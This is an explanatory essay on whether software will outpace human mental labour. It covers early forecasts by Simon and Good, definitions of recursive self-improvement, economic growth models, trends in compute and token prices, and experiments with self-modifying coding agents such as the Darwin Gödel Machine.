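# Will automated mental labour outpace human mental labour?

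## What would it mean for machines to outpace human mental labour?

Automated mental labour is thinking work, such as analysis, writing, coding, design or research, that software does in place of a person. Computers took over some mental labour early, beginning with arithmetic. Since the late 1950s, some scientists and commentators have expected software to outpace human mental labour. Their usual reason is that software can learn skills nobody programmed into it and can also write software, whereas an older machine such as a loom stayed the same until an engineer redesigned it.

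### The argument

In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. Software can do mental work.
2. Software can learn, so it can gain skills that no programmer spelled out.
3. Designing and writing software is itself mental work, so software can help to improve software.
4. Each improvement makes software better at finding the next one, by enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.
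5. Human capacity for mental work grows slowly, because it depends on births, schooling and years of practice.

Therefore the capacity of software feeds on itself, overtakes that of people and keeps pulling away.

Most of the dispute is about whether each improvement speeds up research enough to offset the difficulty of finding the next. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham 2026) collects statements of the idea from 28 publications, including the philosopher David Chalmers's (2010) "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. One can reject this thesis and still accept the other statements. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much work to find as the one before, but makes software only 10% more productive at finding improvements. Each improvement still helps to find the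 next, but each round takes about 1.8 times as long as the last, so progress slows down.

A weaker conclusion holds even if AI does little to speed up its own development. Software will still overtake people at mental labour if they keep improving it faster than they improve themselves and nothing stops it short of human level.

### Simon, Good and Grey

Herbert Simon, who later won both the Turing Award in computing and the Nobel prize in economics, made the case early and very confidently. In a 1957 speech written with Allen Newell, he said that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would grow to match the range of the human mind. *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020) reprints the passage.

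Three years later, the editors of a volume asked Simon the question "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes his answer at length. Simon predicted that in much less than twenty-five years people would have the technical means to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations". He expected machines to be able to replace the brain's problem-solving first, probably within a decade, and thought that replacing eyes, hands and legs would take longer.

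Simon made a separate forecast of what firms would do with the machines. He based it on comparative advantage, the principle that a worker or machine should take the tasks where its lead over the alternatives is largest, even if it is better at everything. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he reasoned, firms will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. An hour of computer time replaces a thousand hours of bookkeeping or a hundred of stenography, so a firm with limited computer time will use it for bookkeeping first. Once computer time is cheap enough to cover dictation as well, firms no longer have this reason to employ stenographers.

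In the passages that Langlois quotes, computers gain ground because people have learned to write better programs for them. The statistician I. J. Good (1959) described a feedback loop in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. Once people had a good enough machine, he wrote, they could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He added that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

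The better-known statement came six years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth, *All quotes from Irving John Good's*).

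This argument depends heavily on its definition of an ultraintelligent machine. Good began with a machine that already beats people at everything, including machine design, so he didn't have to explain how a merely useful machine becomes an ultraintelligent one. Even if each machine designs a better one, the improvements may not stay large, because a series of machines can improve forever and still approach a ceiling. Chalmers fills that gap with an assumption, his proportionality thesis.

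The popular version came from CGP Grey, who makes explanatory videos under that pen name and posted the fifteen-minute *Humans Need Not Apply* on YouTube in August 2014. Grey argues that "mechanical minds" will push people out of the economy as "mechanical muscles" pushed out horses, though "not immediately, not everywhere", a qualification quoted in Mic's *A Simple Video Explains Exactly Why We All Need to Worry*. The blog kottke.org, in *Humans need not apply*, reduced his case to two ideas that together make automation inevitable: technology gets better, cheaper and faster at a rate that biology can't match, and economics always wins.

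According to Vice's *Why automation today is like computers in the 1980s*, the mechanical minds in Grey's video include bots that can teach themselves things nobody programmed them to do. Grey's example is the stock market. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *Bots already dominate the stock exchanges. Your job is next*, transcribed the narration, which says the market is mostly "bots that taught themselves to trade stocks" dealing with other self-taught bots, and that these bots decide what to buy and sell instead of executing a person's orders. Even if markets do work like that, which is an empirical question, the example shows only bots learning a skill, not designing better bots. Grey's conclusion doesn't depend on bots designing better bots, since it requires only that technology improve faster than biology, whoever does the improving.

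His comparison with horses also shifts the subject slightly, from who is better at the work to who gets paid for it. Simon had already discussed horses in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*. According to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019), he pointed out that the number of horses fell soon after demand for them did, and that this doesn't necessarily happen with workers. Wages are a separate question from whether software outpaces people, since the stenographers in Simon's example still have jobs even though they are a hundred times slower than the computer.

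### Five senses of "outpace"

Simon's forecast that machines would duplicate human problem-solving within a decade proved hard even to assess. Langlois wrote in 2002 that it "may or may not have happened yet", depending on what counts as duplicating. "Outpace" is similarly ambiguous, because a machine can overtake a person in at least five respects. In a hypothetical case, a program translates a novel in ten minutes and a human translator needs four months.

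| Respect | What to compare | The novel |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Time to finish one piece of work | The program wins by a huge margin |
| Quality | How good the result is for a given reader and purpose | The translator wins if the program flattens the jokes and loses a character's dialect |
| Cost | Money per piece, at the quality the buyer requires | It depends on how long an editor spends repairing the program's draft |
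| Total quantity | All the translation that programs or people do in a year | Programs probably win, because they also translate menus and messages that nobody would have paid a person to translate |
| Rate of improvement | How fast any of the above changes | The program can win while it is still the worse translator |

The answers affect one another. If the editor needs three months to repair the draft, the program's lead in speed shrinks from four months to one, and its lead in cost may vanish. We can't infer much about translators from a huge lead in total quantity, since most of the extra text is work they never did. When Simon compared computers with executives making investment decisions, he was careful to stipulate that the quality of the decisions was the same and let only the speed vary.

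Of the ways machines could outpace people, improving faster matters most for the feedback argument, but it is easy to confuse with being better at the work. A translation program that goes from very bad to mediocre in a year has improved faster than any human translator, yet a publisher would still be right not to use it. A program that already translates better than any person may have stopped improving.

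Most comparisons of this kind concern a single task, but people are paid to do jobs, which combine many tasks. The translator also telephones the author about an ambiguous sentence, argues with the publisher over the deadline, and answers for any glaring mistake a reviewer finds. Simon's executive makes investment decisions and handles employees' grievances. Simon expected that if computers were a hundred times faster at the first and ten times faster at the second, they would take over the investment decisions and executives would spend their time on grievances. Software would then have automated one of the job's tasks, and the executive would still have a job made up of different work.

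The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has proposed judging a whole sector by what would happen if all the people were removed, a test Cunningham includes in his collection. A sector reaches "adequacy" when the machines can first produce anything at all by themselves, even with great difficulty. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the sector down more than removing the people. At "supremacy", output would rise if the people left, presumably because they had been getting in the way. Software could be faster than people at nearly every task in a sector and still fall short of adequacy, if the sector can't do without the few remaining tasks.

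### Models, weights and agents

The systems at the centre of the current debate are neural networks. A finished network, called a model, is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a piece of text, and computes an output, such as a likely next word. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. During training, a program sets the weights by feeding the network an example, measuring how far the output falls from the desired one, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this an enormous number of times. The network's architecture, which specifies what calculations happen and in what order, exists as ordinary program code before training starts.

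A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps. It picks an action, such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and then picks the next action. An ordinary program around the model, called the agent scaffold, makes this possible by giving the model tools, keeping its notes and passing on its instructions.

All of this needs computing power, or compute, which developers use in three ways. Training compute produces the final model. Experimental compute goes to testing research ideas, often by training small models. Inference compute runs the finished model, so it determines how many copies can run at once and how long each can work on a problem. A laboratory that replaced its researchers with agents would need inference compute to run the agents and experimental compute to test their ideas. METR, a research organisation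 that measures what AI systems can do, lists training compute, inference compute and experiments as separate things that could run short.

Learning a skill differs from rewriting an architecture. A chess program can start with the rules, play millions of games against itself, and become much stronger as its weights change. Its architecture and training procedure stay the same, so it gets better at chess without becoming a better learner. To redesign itself, a system would have to alter the code that defines the network or its training, train a new model from that code, and check whether the new model beats the old one. An agent can also make easier changes, such as adding to its notes or editing its own scaffold, without changing its weights.

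Researchers use confusingly similar names for all of these. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, from a system revising its own answer to a system doing AI research. Learning can still lead to redesign, because a model that has learned to program well can apply that skill to its successor's code. The feedback argument relies on this link.

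### Rival definitions of recursive self-improvement

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) to describe what a "seed AI" would do. A seed AI is an AI designed to understand and modify itself. The phrase became popular on social media in 2026, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, after the AI company Anthropic reported on how much of its own code its models were writing. By then people meant quite different things by it.

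METR has sorted the uses of the phrase, all of which refer to feedback in which more capable models help to produce better models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply it to any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic require full autonomy, meaning an AI system that can design and develop its own successor without people. They add that this hasn't happened yet and is not inevitable. Clark has also distinguished this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories become more productive and the gains compound.

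Someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun could be describing several different situations. Suppose a laboratory's models double on some measure of capability every twelve months. If giving its researchers AI assistants cuts the doubling time to ten months, and it stays there, AI progress is feeding back into AI research, but growth is still exponential, only at a higher rate. If the next doublings take eight months, then six, then four, growth has become faster than exponential, which could happen while people still direct every project. A fully autonomous system might also design its successors for years at a steady or even falling pace.

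Doubling times could also shrink for a more ordinary reason, such as the laboratory buying more chips every year. Partly for this reason, it is more useful to ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. METR's researchers frame the question this way and have dropped "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. Self-sustaining acceleration does not have to lead to a vertical asymptote, the date at which the growth curve would go straight up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches one.

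## Why might mental automation grow differently from physical automation?

Software can spread differently from machinery even if it never redesigns itself, because it can be copied. A factory must pay for parts and assembly for every robot it builds, whereas a developer can train a model once and copy the file. Every copy still needs a physical machine to run on, which narrows the difference.

### A robot, a person and a model

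The table gives rough, typical answers for a welding robot, an accountant and a language model that prepares accounts. Most of these answers have exceptions.

| | Robot | Trained person | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first | Design, prototypes, a factory | Upbringing, schooling, practice | Research and a training run |
| Cost of the next | Parts and assembly | The same again | Copying a file, plus chips and electricity |
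| Time to acquire a skill | Hours if a new program is enough, months if it needs new parts | Months or years | Weeks or months of training, or minutes if written instructions are enough |
| Passing the skill on | Easy between robots with the same body | Slow, since each learner has to practise | Immediate, since the copy has the same weights |
| Speed | Motors, loads and safety rules limit it | Changes little over a career | Rises with faster chips |
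| Upgrading | New program, often new parts | More training | Replace the file |
| Wear | Joints and motors wear out | People tire, age and retire | The weights don't wear, but the chips do |

Training an AI model is expensive, but the finished weights are a file that can be copied quickly. Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the trillion weights of Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, take up 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. A file that size takes about seven minutes to copy over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. If a training run costs $100 million, the training cost per copy is $100,000 with a thousand copies running and $100 with a million. Human training costs don't fall in this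 way, because each new accountant has to be trained individually, at about the same cost as the first.

Every copy of a model starts with what the model learned in training. Its weights normally don't change while it runs, so whatever it works out about one client's books doesn't reach the other copies. To pool that experience, the developer has to collect records from many copies, train a new version on them and release it. Every copy then benefits from the pooled experience, which no human profession manages. The copies also share the same blind spots. If the model misreads a tax rule, it probably misreads it for every client, while ten thousand accountants would make a variety of mistakes.

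Robots can share learning too. A manufacturer that finds a better way to weld a seam can send the new program to every robot with the same arm, but it can't copy the arm itself that way. The useful distinction is therefore between instructions and physical action, and a robot involves both.

### Instructions and physical action

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, build a model of the whole economy on that line. Economists usually divide the inputs to production into capital and labour. Growiec and his co-authors divide them into "hardware", which is anything that performs physical action, and "software", which is anything that supplies instructions. Their terms cover people as well as machines: muscles count as hardware, and thinking counts as software. In symbols:

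- Output = F(X, S)
- Hardware: X = L + K, human physical labour plus machines
- Software: S = H + Ψ, human mental work plus computer programs

Machines can replace people in supplying either hardware or software, but hardware and software are hard to substitute for each other. A bakery needs both an oven and a recipe to produce anything. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which the model assumes is below one between hardware and software. With a fixed amount of hardware, even unlimited software would therefore produce only limited output.

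The two sources of instructions grow for different reasons:

- Human mental work: H = A × h × N
- Computer programs: Ψ = A × ψ × χK

In the model, A is technological knowledge, which people and programs both use. Human mental labour also depends on the number of workers, N, and their average skill, h. Automated mental labour depends on how well programs perform the tasks, ψ, and the stock of computers to run them on, χK. Both skill terms have ceilings. Human skill is limited because people can't rewire their brains, extra schooling brings diminishing returns, and skills are lost when people die. A program can't be better than the best possible program for its task. With skill limited on both sides, the comparison depends on the numbers of workers and computers, and only computers can grow without limit per person. In the model, programs can spread to every available computer because copying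 them costs almost nothing.

The long-run outcome depends on whether programs can do all the necessary thinking or only most of it. If a program drafts a thousand sets of accounts an hour, but a person must check each one and can check only two an hour, the firm finishes two an hour. Growiec (2023), in *Industry 4.0?*, works out both cases over the long run. If some essential mental step always needs a person, the supply of instructions remains tied to how many people there are and how skilled they are, although growing knowledge still raises it. If programs can do every essential step, instructions grow with the stock of computers and eventually become plentiful. Hardware then limits output, and the economy grows as fast as it can build more machines.

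That growth rate is g = sαa − δ, where s is the share of output that the economy invests, αa is the yearly output of one unit of machinery with ample instructions, and δ is the share of machinery that wears out each year. If the economy invests 40% of output, a unit of machinery yields 0.3 units of output a year, and 5% of machinery wears out each year, growth is 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.07, or 7% a year. This result holds only if existing knowledge helps researchers find more.

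In this model, growth becomes faster than before but settles at a steady exponential rate, so I. J. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't occur. Growiec and colleagues say that an explosion would require hardware itself to improve endlessly, doing ever more physical work with the same energy, which the laws of thermodynamics rule out. They still expect growth to accelerate by an order of magnitude.

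The model is useful for working out what would follow from full automation, but it is much weaker evidence that full automation will happen, because its basic version assumes that no essential mental task is permanently beyond programs. It also assumes that energy, raw materials and data never run short, and it ignores laws that restrict copying. On the model's account, CGP Grey's comparison with horses holds for physical work, where people have "long gone the way of horses", but not yet for mental work. The Industrial Revolution is weak evidence about whether it will, since the people whom machines displaced then could move into mental work.

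### Copies are cheap, running them isn't

An extra copy of an AI model needs a chip to run on. Epoch AI's chip database lists Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, at $25,000, with a maximum power draw of 700 watts. A data centre draws roughly twice as much power as the chips inside it, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which also notes that AI chips last several years, though the exact lifetime is controversial. If an H100 runs without a break for four years and electricity costs 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the chip costs about 71 cents an hour and the electricity 14 cents, excluding servers, cabling and the building.

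That is far below an accountant's wage, but it isn't the cost of a copy, because chips and copies don't match one to one. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips. The rack has to read the model's weights from memory however few people are using it, so serving one user wastes most of its capacity, and each additional user adds very little cost. In the basic version of the calculation, this holds up to about 870 simultaneous users, after which the rack can't produce any more text in total and extra users only slow each other down. That limit assumes requests of about 8,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. At 25,000 tokens per request, it falls to about 130 users. An agent that has to keep a long project in view therefore takes up far more hardware than a chatbot answering a short question.

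A developer can copy its model for free but may not have enough chips to run the copies, and chips may already be in short supply. In the same analysis, the newest Nvidia chips in place at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second from a model like this, depending on how much text each request contains. Epoch AI expects capacity for a model of fixed size to grow about 3.4 times a year, while rough indicators of demand were growing about tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the current traffic are.

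Physical machines, like software, can help make more of their kind. A lathe can cut parts for another lathe, and robots can assemble robots. In Growiec's fully automated economy, machines drive growth by producing more machines, with computers supplying the instructions that people used to supply. Storing instructions separately from the machine is also an old idea. The Jacquard loom of 1804, which Growiec and his co-authors count among the first programmable machines, read its pattern from punched cards, and a mill owner could copy a set of cards for every loom in the building.

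Improvements can spread faster in mental automation than in physical automation. If an engineer designs a lathe that works twice as fast, a factory still has to replace its old lathes one by one. If a programmer finds a way to run a model with half the computing, every suitable chip already in place can do twice as much work as soon as the new version arrives. This is possible because instructions make up nearly the whole job in mental work. A mill owner could swap the cards that held a loom's instructions, but better cards improved the pattern without making the shuttle move faster.

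Copying is also limited by the supply of chips. A laboratory with enough chips for 10,000 copies of a model can fill them all in an afternoon, but after that its output grows only as fast as it buys chips. Self-modification could lift that limit, either by cutting the computing that each task needs or by making the model capable of tasks it used to fail. Human engineers can make both kinds of improvement too, but self-modification adds a supply of engineers that grows with the software. This closes the feedback loop that Good described, which copying alone never does.

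### Counting tasks

Automated mental labour can grow quickly even without the loop. Suppose the stock of AI chips, measured in computing power, doubles every seven months, and better methods halve the computing needed per task every year. The stock then grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, each year. If the share of chips doing this work stays the same, the number of tasks they can run grows by a factor of about 3.3 × 2 = 6.6 each year.

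If the human research workforce grew by 5% a year, an illustrative figure, there would be 28% more researchers after five years, while the chips could run about 12,500 times as many tasks. Even if software began by doing only a thousandth as many tasks as people, it would match them in under four years.

The chip figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate that the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Epoch AI also found that capacity tripled in 2025. More recent sales suggest slower growth. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, compared with about sixfold growth in 2023. These figures measure additions rather than the total stock, but if additions keep growing at the recent rate, growth in the stock will drift towards that rate too. At 2.5 times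 a year, the example gives fivefold growth a year and about 3,100 times as many tasks after five years, a quarter of the earlier answer.

Counting arithmetic operations may understate growth in capacity to run AI agents, which depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips. According to a November 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

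Human mental capacity has no comparable figure. In Growiec's terms, it can grow through more workers, more skill per worker or more shared knowledge, and the first two grow slowly. Even so, Growiec and colleagues found that growth in human skills contributed more to US economic growth from 1968 to 2019 than anything else, with digital software second. According to a study they cite, the world's general-purpose computing capacity had been growing by 58% a year since the 1980s, far faster than any human workforce. Human skills still contributed more because, for most of that time, computers couldn't do most of the thinking.

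### The price of a fixed capability

Halving the computing per task each year was an assumption. Nobody publishes the computing behind every commercial model, so researchers look at prices instead.

Developers sell access to models by the token, and the price per token has fallen a long way. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median price per million tokens at about $30 in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. Estimates of the fall since 2020, when OpenAI charged $60 for GPT-3, depend heavily on which later model is used for comparison. The same paper reports a 600-fold fall to Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost $0.10 in February 2025. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports a 60-fold fall to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cost $1 in 2026, meaning the price roughly halved every year. Neither comparison holds model quality fixed.

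Price per token is also a poor guide to the price of a task, because newer models often write long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price falls from $10 to $2 per million tokens but the model writes 20,000 tokens instead of 2,000, the price of the task rises from 2 cents to 4 cents.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by pricing whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token then available, and tracks the models that gave the best value. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming questions fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI had reported falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level of performance. The paper attributes its lower figure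 partly to counting the extra tokens and partly to leaving out the earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Only part of that fall in price comes from using less computing, since chips also get cheaper and competition cuts profit margins. To isolate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at models whose weights anyone can download, where competition leaves sellers little room for a markup, and then divided out the falling price of hardware. They found that better methods brought an improvement of about three times a year. The assumed halving is more cautious than their central estimate but within the uncertainty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. With chip growth of 3.3 times a year, the number of tasks would grow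 5 to 22 times a year across that interval.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower fall in prices. He combined thousands of benchmark scores into one capability scale and estimated how the listed price per token changed for a model of constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, it fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). That makes it about 1.7 times cheaper each year, far less than 5 or 10 times. The average listed price rose slightly, so all of the fall came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Half of the fall happened in two months of 2025, and the price at constant capability didn't fall between January and July 2026.

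The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's team follow a buyer who always switches to the best bargain, while Zhu averages over all models on sale, including those that hardly anyone buys. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model in the upper range of capability, the price fell faster, by about 57% a year, but this was still well below Gundlach's range. Gundlach's data also stop before the months in 2026 when prices were flat. Zhu's own rate is sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the central estimate drops to about 29% a year, and the interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall.

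The price of a completed task matters most here. Zhu withdrew an earlier result about it and concluded that his data don't establish a decline, but this isn't evidence that the price didn't fall. His token counts come from one measurement in the summer of 2026, and his sample covers only 14 of the 87 models used in a rival estimate. In that estimate, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI find that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. It seems safe to say that a fixed capability became much cheaper between 2023 and 2025, but it is much less clear whether its price kept falling that fast in 2026.

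### More tasks or better ones

All of these growth rates cover only tasks that the model can already do. Extra copies help with harder tasks if somebody can recognise a right answer. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred tries. But if it has no chance of solving the problem, more tries don't help. And if checking an answer takes as long as producing it, extra tries mostly create more checking work. A research group that needs one good idea can't substitute ten thousand mediocre ones, especially when they all come from the same model weights and resemble each other.

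Better work has also tended to need more computing per task. While the price of achieving any given score fell, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best models on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned at greater length. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending on running the models.

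This changes the worked example. If the price of a frontier attempt triples in a year while a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing, each attempt uses about 3.9 times as much computing as before, assuming profit margins stay the same. A chip stock that grows to 3.3 times its size can then run about 15% fewer frontier attempts than the year before, though it can run several times as many of last year's tasks.

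## What can AI systems learn and rewrite by themselves?

Running more copies of a model produces more of the work it can already do. To do harder work, or the same work with less computing, the software has to change. Researchers have let AI systems make such changes at five levels, from an agent's own notes to the procedure that trains new models. The examples in the table are for an agent that prepares accounts.

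| What changes | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and skills | The agent records that one client writes the month before the day | Prepare that client's next accounts |
| Weights | The model trains on solved cases that it produced itself | Run the training, then set an exam |
| Agent scaffold | The agent writes a tool that checks whether the columns balance | Prepare a batch of sample accounts |
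| Code that trains and runs models | A faster program for the multiplications inside the network | Time it and check that the answers stay the same |
| Training recipe and architecture | A new rule for how the network learns from its errors | Train a model from scratch and compare it with the old one |

Changes near the bottom of the table generally take longer to test but have wider effects. For example, a note helps with one client, while a better learning rule helps every model trained with it.

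### Proof and trial

Nearly all of these systems work by trial and error. A model proposes a change, a program runs the changed version on some tasks, a test scores the results, and a rule determines whether the change stays. The process then repeats, starting from whatever was kept. In the experiments below, people chose the goal and the test, and usually the rule as well.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which could rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving, without relying on trial, that the rewrite would raise its expected utility, meaning how well it could expect to do at its goal. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build a system that fully rewrites itself until powerful language-model agents arrived.

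It is hard to prove that an AI system's change to its own code will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which should help a programming agent but may confuse it if the tool was designed for a different setup. Without strong assumptions about the model and the task, no proof can settle whether the tool helps, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues used experiments instead. This made self-modification practical, but experiments are weaker evidence than proof because they show only that a change helped on the tasks tested.

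### Learning after release

An agent can learn by keeping notes, without any change to its model. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) distinguishes memory, which is information the agent stores and looks up later, from skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with scripts attached. If the accounting agent spends an hour working out how a client arranges its files, a short note saves that hour next year, both for that agent and for any other copy that can read the note.

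Continual learning is learning that continues after a system is released. Several recent systems do this without changing their weights. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes two of them, RSIAgent and MetaSkill-Evolve. RSIAgent explores an environment and builds up a memory of it, while MetaSkill-Evolve revises its skills in a fast loop and a higher-level "meta-skill" in a slower one. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own programming tools in the middle of a job, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls it the first software agent to keep changing itself as it works.

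An agent that relies on notes has to find and reread the right one each time, and a note can't supply an ability that the model lacks altogether. Gains from extra attempts can also easily look like gains from memory, so *Compile Once, Run Cheap* counts a gain as self-improvement only if it is measured against a comparison run.

Training can give a model abilities it didn't have before. Games such as chess suit self-training because the rules settle who won.

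Outside games, a model that trains itself needs training material and a way to judge it. In SEAL (Zweiger and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a new text and writes its own training examples from it, and a program then updates the model's weights using those examples. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, trains the model to write the kind of examples that improve its answers to researcher-supplied questions about the text.

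Self-generated data may stop being useful fairly quickly. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that it largely restates what the model already holds. New training can also damage old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), so the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looks for retained capabilities as well as new gains. A single bad lesson is also hard to remove from a model's weights, unlike a bad note, which is easy to delete.

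### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own scaffold. It is worth following closely because its designers also ran it with important parts removed.

It began with one deliberately simple programming agent. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose weights stayed fixed throughout. It had one tool for running commands and another that could view or overwrite only whole files. The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, with hidden checks of whether the agent's fix works. The starting agent solved 20.0% of the problems.

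Each round went like this:

1. A selection program picked a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favoured agents with high scores and few working offspring, but even a poor agent had some chance.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read the record of a task the parent had failed. It then described one general improvement, in the form of a request to a software engineer.
3. The parent carried out the request on its own code, which produced a new agent.
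4. The new agent attempted 10 tasks. If it could still edit code, it attempted 50 more, and the strongest agents went on to 200.
5. The new agent joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, two weeks and about $22,000, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems. It could now view a range of lines and replace a particular piece of text. It also made several attempts at each problem and had a model choose the best. A human programmer would consider all these changes sensible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, which is the reason for keeping weak agents in the archive.

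Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages. The Polyglot comparison used a sample of 50 tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the highest scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
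| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version in which the starting agent makes every change matters most for the feedback argument. Its score still rose by 19 points, so most of the full system's 30-point gain on SWE-bench didn't require improved agents to make the changes. The other 11 points suggest that improved agents made better changes. About 51% of the agents produced by the full system could still edit code, compared with about 33% when the starting agent made every change. However, the starting-agent version cost about $10,000 to run and the full system cost more than twice as much, so greater spending may explain part of the gap.

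Some of the gain carried over to other models and tasks. When the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the original model, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the improved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. The gains of the agent that had developed on Polyglot carried over much less. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, and with other models it beat the starting agent on Polyglot by little more than one percentage point.

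The starting agent was so basic that it had obvious room for improvement, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models need simpler scaffolds on such benchmarks. The best agent roughly matched the best open-source agent whose score the SWE-bench team had reproduced, but scored below the best closed agents. People also chose the test, set the rules of the archive and designed the diagnosis step.

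### Later scaffolds

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on being tested on the same skill it needs to modify itself. This is roughly true of programming, but a system that got better at writing poetry wouldn't necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which can edit both. The new system matched the old one's gains on programming. It also improved at reviewing research papers and at designing rewards for training robots, where earlier systems struggled unless someone customised them. The changes it made to itself included adding a lasting memory and a way to track how earlier versions had performed.

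Other successors changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to build on by how well their descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may lead to excellent ones. *FreeEvolve* (2026) gives Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a file of instructions and lets it run the whole search. The agent decides which version to edit, what to test and when to stop.

Self-modification has also moved from general programming to AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI with two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a small model, within a fixed dollar budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent and keeps the new version if it does better. The research agent sees one set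 of scores while it works and is graded on a hidden set.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

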